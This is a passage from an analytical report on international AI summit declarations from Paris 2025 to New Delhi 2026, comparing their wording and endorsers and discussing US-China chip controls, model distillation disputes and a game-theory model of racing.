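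In *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (2025), Hersey reported that the drafters were retreating on human rights, job protection, the environment and governance as well as safety. They also gave the United Nations more prominence and the OECD less, which probably suited China and the developing countries, most of which do not belong to the OECD. The expert Jessica Galissaire told Euronews (2025) that when so many countries draft together, the result is often "a very weak statement, or even platitudes".

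One late change to the text shows how cautious the governments were. In the version that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February, they said they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final version they only took note of discussions in other forums, as they had in a draft of 30 January. A working group of 29 states, along with companies, international organisations and civil society groups, had met for seven months to work on the map. Its French and Indian chairs, Verdier and Singh, described the work in their own names in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Most likely, some government did not want to endorse even an unfinished map, though the drafts do not show which one.

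### Who endorsed it

Of the 28 original supporters of the Bletchley Declaration, 22 are on the Canadian list. The United States and the United Kingdom are missing, as are Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which may have refused or not replied in time. The list also has 36 countries that did not originally support the declaration. Most of those from outside the EU, such as Cambodia, Mexico, Senegal and South Africa, are developing countries.

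Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that China's support surprised some observers, since it had stayed off both lists in Seoul. But the wider agenda gave China several things it had been asking for. The governments promised to help developing countries build AI skills and reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel. They also favoured open models "in compliance with countries frameworks", a condition that leaves China's censorship rules intact.

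India co-chaired the summit and was named the next host. Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for open-source systems and "people-centric applications", subjects that had been marginal at Bletchley Park. The wide agenda therefore served both countries' interests.

### Vance's speech

Vice President J.D. Vance spoke on 11 February, during his first trip abroad in office. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In the speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he made four main points: American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", AI must stay free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs for American workers.

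He opposed regulation partly because he thought it hurt competition, since large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules that small ones cannot. He therefore advised leaders to be suspicious when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation. He complained that the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, burdens small firms with legal costs, and that the EU's Digital Services Act makes companies police opinions. He added that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening their rules on its technology companies.

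The point about small firms is a fair criticism of a law like the GDPR, which applies to almost every business that handles personal data. It is weaker against rules for frontier AI, because the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply only to the most powerful ones, which few small firms could afford to build.

Vance then warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments. He said they had subsidised and exported cheap surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, and that buying from them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but its vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, was sitting a few yards away, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. France and India obtained China's endorsement of a common text the same day.

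Yet Vance said the world needed "international regulatory regimes" that help the technology develop. He also spoke warmly about jobs, energy and investment, which were all on the French agenda, but he approached them differently. On energy, he wanted more power stations for data centres, while the statement's drafters wanted to study how much power AI uses and how that affects the environment.

Macron defended regulation as necessary for public trust. But the European Commission was already moving some way towards Vance's position. Hersey noted that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised to cut bureaucracy when she spoke after Vance, and that within hours the Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to help people harmed by AI win compensation.

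### Why the United States refused

The American government declined to give reasons for its refusal, according to the Law Gazette, so every explanation is an inference from the speech or from anonymous briefings.

According to a Reuters report cited by PYMNTS, a source close to the organisers said they had expected the refusal because Washington resists strict regulation. That explanation fits the speech better than it fits the statement, which contains no rules for developers. CSIS relays a different account, in which the Americans objected to the emphasis on multilateral bodies and to references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

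The second account is more plausible. Trump was closing federal diversity programmes and had ordered withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement, and the text had "Inclusive" and "Sustainable" in its title. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had read the leaked draft of 30 January and told Transformer that signing would not be in the new administration's interests. Transformer named "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability" as the likely obstacles. The United States refused to sign, as predicted, but that does not prove that these words were the reason. The administration might have disliked the passages on the UN just as much.

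### Why the United Kingdom refused

The British government explained on the day that it agreed with much of the text but that the drafters had not provided "enough practical clarity on global governance" or dealt adequately with "harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025), a government minister, gave the same reasons in almost the same words five months later in a letter answering a question from the House of Lords. The letter shows that the official position was stable, but it is not independent evidence that these reasons were the real motive.

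Many people suspected Britain was following Washington. Keir Starmer's spokesperson denied it and said officials were "not aware of the US reasons or position". Another spokesperson said the decision was about "our own national interest", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a British trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

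The complaint about security is believable because it fits Britain's earlier summit and the new name Britain gave its AI institute that month. The complaint about governance is harder to accept because the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had drafted, was no clearer about which organisation should do what. PYMNTS reported that a British government source also mentioned specific language Britain had been unable to change, but the report did not identify that language.

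Britain joined a separate coalition on sustainability, so that was not its objection to the declaration. Britain and the United States probably had different objections. Britain wanted more in the text on security, while the United States seems to have wanted less on inclusion and the environment. The American refusal may still have made it easier for Britain to refuse, since Britain would not be the only one of its allies to do so. This is a guess about motives, and no published document confirms or refutes it.

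### The narrower texts

Several groups at or around the summit produced texts on single subjects.

| Text | Who joined | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| Main statement | 58 countries at the close, the EU and the African Union Commission | Six broad priorities |
| Joint analysis of cyber risks | France's cybersecurity agency and 19 international partners | Advice on securing AI systems |
| Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI | 10 countries, 37 technology companies and others | Research and standards on AI's environmental effects |
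| Paris Charter on AI in the Public Interest | 10 countries | Open models, accountability and public benefit |
| Council of Europe treaty on AI | Canada and Japan, adding to earlier signatories | Legal duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |

The cyber analysis attracted more foreign partners than the coalition or the charter, probably because technical agencies wrote it and its conclusions were modest. The French agency ANSSI's press release *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) says that AI systems are still software and that ordinary attacks, such as hijacking a user's account, remain the most credible threat to them. The partners also described newer methods, such as poisoning a model's training data. Agencies from Canada, Germany, Singapore and the United Kingdom were among the signatories, according to Digital Watch's *France’s ANSSI and international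 partners advocate risk-based approach for secure AI systems*. The document is about protecting AI from attackers, so Britain could sign it and still complain that the leaders had neglected the threat AI poses to national security.

The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists Chile, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Norway, South Korea and the United Kingdom as backers of the environmental coalition. It does not list the governments of the United States, China or India. But the American chip company Nvidia and the Chinese technology company Baidu both joined, which suggests that the subject was acceptable to some firms in both countries.

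India joined the public-interest charter, along with Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted*. China did not, although it had endorsed much the same language about public-interest AI in the main statement.

Only 13 of the 58 countries that endorsed the main statement are listed for either the coalition or the charter, although both deal with subjects the statement had called priorities. This may overstate the reluctance of the other 45, because the organisers may not have invited everyone and a small ministry may lack the staff to join several projects. Still, joining one of these projects is better evidence that a government cared about its subject than endorsing a statement that covered everything.

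The treaty gained only two new signatures in Paris, but it imposes the most demanding obligations on its members. It is the first legally binding international treaty on AI (Council of Europe, 2025), though it takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it.

### Whether another subject would have kept Washington and London

Critics who wanted more on safety thought France had wasted the summit. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the meeting a "missed opportunity". The successive drafts support the critics on one point, since they show that the governments abandoned the monitoring of earlier promises. Britain's complaint about national security also suggests that a stronger text on security might have secured its signature, one of the two that were missing.

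Such a text is much less likely to have persuaded the United States to sign. Vance told the summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". His government was three weeks old and still writing its AI policy, and Worldcrunch described the Paris text as the first international document drafted since Trump's return. American diplomats had little time to negotiate changes and perhaps little wish to. This supports the view that no choice of subject would have persuaded Washington to sign that month.

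That view goes slightly too far, because a year later the same administration endorsed a broad declaration in New Delhi, after India had chosen wording that it could accept. A short statement in Paris could also have covered Vance's themes of jobs, investment and plentiful electricity. It is impossible to know whether he would have signed it in February 2025, partly because France changed the subject and size of the meeting at the same time as the American government changed.

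There is also a case that France chose well. An article from eTrade for all argues that Paris brought clarity by moving the debate from safety towards innovation and the public good. A summit only about frontier risks offers little to a government whose hospitals cannot afford AI. France also brought China back and added many developing countries. However, this wider group promised little on the new subjects, which weakens the case.

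A week before the leaders met, the press reported that the United States might not sign the statement because of its wording, but the French government kept the title. More safety language would probably have pleased Britain, and removing "inclusive" and "sustainable" might have pleased the United States, but neither change was likely to win over both. France would have had a better chance of getting both signatures with a short common statement on opportunity and a separate one on national security for the governments that cared about it.

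## Writing a text that everyone will endorse: New Delhi

A year after the American and British refusals in Paris, India got both governments to endorse the next summit's declaration, along with China, Russia and every member of the European Union. The declaration has fewer than 1,000 words, and the governments promised almost nothing in them. Many of its phrases remove a reason that some government might have had to refuse. (The leaders of the BRICS group adopted a different New Delhi Declaration in September 2026, on terrorism and tariffs as well as AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Terror, tariffs and AI* (2026).)

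### When the negotiators finished

EU documents are the best record of the timing. The European Commission asks the member states before it endorses even a non-binding text for the Union, in two steps, the first of which is to tell them that it intends to negotiate. It did so in the Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), dated 15 January, which national officials were due to discuss a week later. The notice covered "a statement or declaration" and "possible related documents", so the Commission apparently did not yet know exactly what India would ask it to endorse.

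On 10 February, staff at the Council of the European Union sent national officials a revised draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It left the number of countries blank and listed the endorsers as "A", "B" and "C". Three days later, the Council attached the same text to a note as the version the Commission would endorse in New Delhi.

The version that India's Ministry of External Affairs published after the summit is nearly identical, with no clauses added or removed. It corrects "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster", changes an American spelling to a British one, and adds a comma. It also removes the blank and replaces the three letters with 92 names.

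The governments had therefore stopped negotiating the text at least nine days before the leaders met on 19 February. In Paris, the drafters were still cutting a phrase about their map of AI governance in the last four days. India's early finish gave ministries time to approve the text and left little room for late surprises, but it also meant that the leaders' discussions in New Delhi could not affect the declaration.

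### What observers say changed earlier

The Council's papers do not show which government asked for which phrase. The main account of the earlier rounds is *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) by DGA Group, a firm that advises companies on politics and regulation. It reports that negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons", and that the final text omits "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech. It also says the EU reportedly withheld support from some of the summit's other products because it thought they duplicated the United Nations' work. DGA Group believes that outside pressure softened the text, but does not say who applied it.

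Other documents support the first two points. Singh and colleagues confirm that the "Safe and Trusted AI" working group, one of seven at the summit, proposed an AI Safety Commons. The declaration has a chapter for each working group, but the chapter for this one is headed "Secure and Trusted AI", and the one for the working group on inclusion is headed "Access for Social Empowerment".

The word "inclusion" still appeared outside the declaration. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of the summit's documents, includes an "Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI". The declaration mentions only an unnamed "voluntary and collaborative platform" for sharing experience, which is probably the same thing. Perrigo noted that government posters across Delhi said that for India, AI stood for "ALL INCLUSIVE".

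The claim about the EU is harder to check, because the EU appears on the list of endorsers without reservation and the declaration does not record who supports which initiative. The claim fits the EU's known preference for existing UN forums, though.

The United States is the most likely source of the first two changes, given its reported objections to the wording in Paris. It was more likely objecting to "AI safety" as the name of a policy than to the word "safe" alone, since Brookings points out that the administration's own guidance tells federal agencies to use AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". Both the United States and the United Kingdom had removed "AI safety" from the titles of their testing institutes in 2025. Japan, which co-chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI, apparently did not object to either word. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs later published a bilateral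 statement in favour of "safe, secure, trustworthy, robust, and inclusive AI".

### How the wording makes agreement easier

In the New Delhi declaration, the governments describe the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI as "voluntary and non-binding". They only "take note of" it, and they add that it promotes access to AI "while respecting national laws". If the declaration had instead said "We adopt the Charter and will widen access to computing power", a government that endorsed it would have been approving the Charter and promising to act.

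In 2001 the UN General Assembly recorded that the phrase "take note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The governments in New Delhi used it six times: for the Charter, a collection of successful AI projects, a network of scientific institutions, the platform for sharing experience, a set of principles for retraining workers, and a guide to AI infrastructure. For the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of tools and tests, they used "recognize the development of", which expresses hardly more approval.

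Only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the Charter itself, compared with 92 for the declaration. If India had written "adopt" instead of "take note", it might have lost many of the declaration's other endorsers.

The New Delhi text uses "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. These words add nothing legally, but they protect a cautious government against the risk that its promises will later become rules. This sometimes happens, as when the EU's code of practice built on voluntary promises that companies had made in Seoul. A government that fears this has a reason to want the label on every item. The words also help governments at home. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, could reject "global governance of AI" in his speech and still let his country endorse the text.

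The governments said that "open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate" can help systems spread across sectors. They did not say who decides what is appropriate, so each government can decide for itself. The United States can support openness without asking its leading companies to publish their best models, and China can support it while keeping the option of restricting its own models later.

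The promise to respect national sovereignty is in the preamble, in the only sentence of the declaration where the governments say what they "will" do: they "will work to foster shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty". A shared understanding could hardly violate anyone's sovereignty, so the phrase makes more sense as a reassurance about the whole document. It also suits both Washington and Beijing because it leaves "sovereignty" undefined.

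The initiatives are optional. The Trusted AI Commons, for example, offers resources that "all can access and adapt to their contexts". A government can download a test from it or ignore it without breaking a promise. This let India keep ideas that would have been difficult to include in the common text. IndiaAI lists 12 documents, including papers on child safety and climate, two subjects the declaration does not mention.

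The drafters also listed rival approaches without choosing among them, so no government has to admit that another country's approach works. In the chapter on security, the governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", "technical solutions" and "appropriate policy frameworks". An American official can quote the voluntary measures. A European can say that the AI Act is an appropriate policy framework, and a Chinese official can say the same of China's rules on content.

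Finally, much of the text consists of statements about AI rather than about governments. Almost any minister could accept that AI "holds the potential to uplift all sections of society", and accepting it does not oblige a government to do anything.

Diplomats have long used such phrases, and they are not dishonest. The governments at Bletchley Park also allowed for national differences. In New Delhi, however, the drafters qualified nearly every sentence in which they might otherwise have asked a government to act.

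### What the declaration leaves out

The words "safety", "risk", "human rights", "inclusive" and "sustainable" do not appear in the text. The governments also do not mention the United Nations, climate change or developing countries as a group. *AI Summitry*, published by CEPA, a research institute that studies transatlantic relations, also observed that "safety" and "risk" were missing.

These omissions match the reported American objections to the Paris text quite closely. According to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*, the American delegation objected to references to existential risk, the environment and a role for the UN. In New Delhi, the governments did not warn of any danger or mention the UN. They recognised AI's "growing demands" on energy and natural resources, but called only for more efficient systems. This match does not prove that the omissions won the American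 endorsement, since the administration had also had a year to settle its policy. But the text is roughly what one would expect if India did set out to remove Washington's reasons for refusing.

China probably did not need the same omissions, because it had endorsed the Paris text. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* quotes an Australian summary of that text as supporting AI that is "human rights-based" and "safe". China has asked since 2023 for the UN to be the centre of AI governance, and it gave that up in New Delhi. In return it got the reference to sovereignty, mild praise for open-source AI, and a sentence about enabling "all countries" to develop AI. Of these, the United States had to accept only the last, which also suits its wish to sell AI abroad.

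Critics said the declaration left out other subjects. Delegates commonly worried that the technology was concentrated in a few hands, but Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* (2026) found that the word "power" appears in the declaration only as part of "empowerment". It also reports that Amnesty International criticised the summit for producing no enforceable measures against harmful uses such as biometric surveillance and predictive policing. Such measures were never likely in a non-binding text supported by Iran, Myanmar and Russia. But the declaration could have included a sentence on human rights, since the governments in Paris had agreed on one.

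### The four declarations compared

Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul Declaration, six in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi text. Such a count measures emphasis better than substance, since the Paris statement refers to AI safety six times but contains no plan to make AI safer.

The table compares the texts on five points. The Seoul column combines the leaders' declaration, published by the UK government, with the longer ministers' text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

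| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | "Catastrophic" harm from frontier AI; cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation | Ministers: chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Harm to the integrity of information; domination of the market by a few companies | None, only "potential security aspects" |
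| Deadlines | None, apart from a plan to meet again in 2024 | Ministers: proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit, as an "ambition" | None | None |
| Bodies created | None; support for an "internationally inclusive" research network | Leaders: a network of AI safety institutes | A public-interest AI platform; observatories on energy and jobs | None by the governments together; several voluntary platforms that they note or recognise |
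| Verbs of obligation | "Resolve", "affirm" | Leaders: "call for", "advocate". Ministers: "affirm the need" | "Launched", "reaffirmed", "note" | "Recognize", "take note"; "will" once, for shared understanding |
| Sovereignty | Policies may differ with "national circumstances" | Leaders: national rules stay separate but should work together | Countries have "ownership of their transition strategies" | Respect for "national sovereignty" and "national laws" |

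The decline was uneven. The only deadline in the table comes from Seoul, and governments supported more new bodies in Paris than at any other summit. The New Delhi text is the least demanding on almost every point, although it mentions respect for sovereignty most explicitly.

Comparing declarations also leaves out what else a summit produces. The scientific report on AI risks that Yoshua Bengio chairs is probably the most lasting result of the Bletchley Park summit, but the declaration does not mention it by name, and Britain presented it to Parliament as a separate outcome. The platforms from New Delhi could likewise prove more useful than the language about them suggests.

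### The wait for more names

The summit closed on Friday 20 February without publishing its declaration. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, told reporters that there was "huge consensus" and that more than 70 countries had signed, but would not give details of the text. He hoped more than 80 would sign and said, "We are just trying to maximize the number," according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the text appeared late on Saturday.

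The European documents support Vaishnaw's explanation. The wording had not changed since 10 February, so the governments were not arguing over a clause that weekend. Because of the delay, *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), a European Commission press release of 20 February, announced that the Commission would endorse a declaration that the host had not yet published.

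India's extra day worked. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* quotes an official release that gives a total of 88 countries and organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to New Kerala's *91 Nations Unite Under New Delhi AI Declaration*. The foreign ministry's list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund. Some sources, including Singh and colleagues, give 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

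About 118 countries took part in the summit, The Pioneer reports, so at least 28 did not endorse the text. None of these was a leading AI power. Some may have objected, but because the text is so mild, it is as likely that a small ministry did not get approval in time or saw no benefit in asking for it.

The New Delhi list includes all of the 28 countries that first endorsed the Bletchley Declaration except Nigeria and Turkey. It also includes several pairs of enemies: Iran and Israel, Russia and Ukraine, and Cuba and the United States. Only 12 African countries are listed, which is few for a summit that India presented as a meeting for the Global South. The African Union Commission, which had endorsed the Paris text, is missing.

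A long list of endorsers like this is better evidence of India's diplomatic reach than of agreement about AI. When a text requires nothing of its signatories, governments decide whether to endorse it mainly on the basis of their relations with the host and who else has signed.

Britain endorsed the New Delhi text even though the text has nothing on global governance and only one vague chapter on security, the two subjects Britain had complained about in Paris. If those had been its decisive reasons for refusing in Paris, it should have refused again. Heise's *AI summit in Paris* mentions reports in February 2025 that Britain thought a joint declaration sensible only if the United States also supported it. Britain's endorsement a year later, when the United States did support one, makes those reports more credible. Britain could also have endorsed the text to avoid offending India or refusing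 twice in a row.

### China's small delegation

Neither the United States nor China sent its head of state, and Kratsios was the highest-ranking American at the summit, according to NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*. DGA Group contrasts the low Chinese turnout with the large turnout of American officials and companies. It finds the absence of Chinese companies particularly strange because delegates talked a great deal about open-source AI, which Chinese laboratories dominate.

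Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation. China had sent a vice minister from the same ministry to Bletchley Park, but a vice premier to Paris. The declaration does not mention the UN, but Chen told the plenary on 19 February that China wanted to carry out a UN resolution on building up countries' AI skills.

China was more involved in the drafting than its delegation suggests. I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that its vice dean, Liang Zheng, was the Chinese expert in the working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency. He joined several rounds of consultations and made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents. The institute has an interest in emphasising its own role, and it does not say which recommendations the drafters accepted. Still, its account is evidence that Chinese experts worked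 on the documents before the summit and that China's endorsement was more than a late courtesy to the host.

China and the United States then described the summit in very different terms. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented it as a platform for the Global South at a time when developing countries were trying to end the "algorithm hegemony of Silicon Valley". The United States and India signed a separate declaration that week, promising an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". India also joined Pax Silica during the summit. Neither interpretation contradicts the New Delhi Declaration, because it leaves out everything that would have favoured either power.

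### Whether the text bridged the gap between Washington and Beijing

Singh and colleagues see the endorsements by the United States, Britain, China and Russia as a sign that India succeeded in balancing different approaches to AI. Brookings is more cautious, but thinks the American endorsement may show some openness to voluntary cooperation.

This argument has some merit. The Trump administration did not have to endorse the text. It had refused one a year earlier with few consequences, and it voted against the UN's new scientific panel on AI the week before the summit. Its endorsement shows that it objects to particular words and institutions rather than to every text that China also supports. India's negotiators learned this by getting the endorsement, and any later host can use that knowledge.

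Others saw the endorsement as a bad sign. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reported that Amba Kak called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". Kak, who helps to run the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, said that American support showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved". She is right that AI companies have nothing to fear from the text. But industry approval does not explain why Cuba and Iran endorsed it, and a simpler explanation is that the declaration imposes no obligations on anyone.

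*What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) compares the declaration with recent trade agreements, such as those the United States made with India and with Indonesia. Those agreements oblige governments to change their laws on matters such as the free flow of data and the protection of trade secrets. The paper calls the declaration's support for shared, open AI resources "merely symbolic". Some of the same governments are involved in both the declaration and the trade agreements, which shows that they can write binding commitments on technology when they want to.

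DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) also found no means of enforcement in the declaration, and expressed hope that the UN's Global Dialogue would add measurable indicators. India could hardly have included them itself, because they would have let outsiders identify which governments were falling short, and many of the drafters' phrases prevent this.

Events since February support the sceptics. In the New Delhi declaration, governments recognised "the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources". Four months later the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two of its best models. The order went against the spirit of the declaration but did not breach it, because the governments had recognised the importance of access without promising to provide it. China would not breach the declaration either if it limited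 foreign access to its strongest models, as the press has reported it might.

India therefore got the United States and China to agree on a text, but it did not require either of them to do anything. The text was also weaker than what they had accepted in November 2023, when both governments endorsed a warning that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The text they endorsed in February 2026 did not mention any harm, even though the models were far more capable by then.

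## The rivalry between the United States and China

The New Delhi text left out the main disputes between the United States and China. The American government restricts China's access to advanced chips and accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, and China responds with its own restrictions. The two governments handle these disputes through export rules, trade talks and meetings between their presidents. They use larger gatherings to discuss subjects on which neither expects the other to gain an advantage.

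Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe. But both have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", she said, which makes bold joint action very hard. Trump had told reporters that month that "whoever wins with AI wins."

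A government that sees AI as a race between the United States and China judges each clause of a summit text by how it would affect the gap between them. Sharing safety tests might reveal to a rival how a model works. A common limit on the size of new models would preserve the American lead if both countries obeyed it, but might end that lead if only the United States did. Such a limit would do little without both countries, even if ninety other governments wanted it.

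### American controls on chips

The United States imposed its first broad limits on selling advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it tightened them to close loopholes, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to send such chips to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries abroad, according to Quartz (2026).

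Trump's second administration has both loosened and tightened the limits. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule, a measure from Biden's last days in office that governed access to AI chips worldwide. That left a loophole through which Chinese companies could buy chips using their operations in other countries, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The department closed the loophole a year later but did not ask data centres to stop using the chips they already had.

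Meanwhile Trump had decided to let China buy the H200, a Nvidia chip one step below the company's best. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used to presume it would refuse a licence for such a sale. It now judges each application separately, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own. Permission to buy more American chips may therefore be worth less to Beijing than it was in 2023. Access to TSMC's factories, which Graylin's contacts in Shanghai asked for, would help Chinese companies make chips of their own design.

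On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the bureau acted against another gap in the controls, which lets Chinese companies that cannot import advanced chips rent them over the internet from data centres in third countries. Overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries must now identify their end users, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Exporters also need extra licences for sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where American officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to obtain the licences, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

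The week before the rule was issued, Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it.

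Trump's remark suggests that the timing of the controls depends partly on how well he is getting on with Xi. He could therefore bargain with the controls, but Congress may reduce his freedom to do so. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. Senators have proposed letting Congress review chip licences and compelling the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

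A summit host has no say over American export controls, though they now affect many of the countries that attend. Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore endorsed the New Delhi Declaration's language on access to AI in February, as did the United States, but nine months later their data centres needed extra American licences.

### China's countermeasures

China's strongest means of pressure is its control of minerals. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and some chip factory equipment. In 2023 China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. It began to require licences for several rare earths in April 2025 and announced much wider controls that October. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea later that month, China suspended the wider controls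 for a year as part of a trade truce.

The truce runs until January 2027. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it but did not settle their dispute over rare earths.

Each government can damage the other's industry, and each offers to do less damage in return for a concession. Such a bargain has to cover chips, minerals and tariffs together, and the two governments negotiate those in their trade talks. A clause in an AI declaration that covered only chips would require the United States to give something up without getting anything in return.

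### The accusation that Chinese firms copied American models

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The resulting model is usually worse than the original, but it costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Developers often distill their own models, for example to make a small version that runs on a phone. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

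On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were among the six, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The American government called the efforts "aggressive, malicious", and China replied that the United States wanted to suppress Chinese companies and build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with American officials, Reuters reported.

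The Chinese defence is correct about the technique but does not address the complaint about whose models the companies used and whether they had permission. Breaking a supplier's terms is also much less serious than stealing a model's parameters. It is unclear how much the companies gained from distillation. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the American version implies the gap would widen again if the copying stopped.

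The dispute also complicates the two governments' shared praise for open-weight models. If a Chinese company publishes a model it trained on Claude's answers, it gives away some of what Anthropic sells. American companies could make copying harder by checking their customers more closely or refusing some, but this would also affect users in the countries that want secure access. A summit text that encourages open models avoids the problem by leaving out how developers trained them.

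### A two-player example

A simple game shows why two governments might both prefer restraint and still not choose it. Suppose each country can either race or restrain itself, which means holding back its most dangerous models until it has good evidence that they are safe. The table gives each country's payoff.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3 for each | United States 0, China 4 |
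| United States races | United States 4, China 0 | 1 for each |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A declaration in favour of restraint does not change these payoffs, so both governments could endorse it and go on racing.

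Suppose that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the winner would be left with technology it could not fully control. If one country restrains, the other now does best to restrain too, which is worth 3. Racing is still the best response to racing, so each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the United States thinks that China will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore the better choice for either government if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to restrain.

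In this version of the game, a summit could help by making each government more confident that the other would not race. The New Delhi text can hardly have done that, because a government that intended to race could endorse it as easily as one that did not.

### What verification could change

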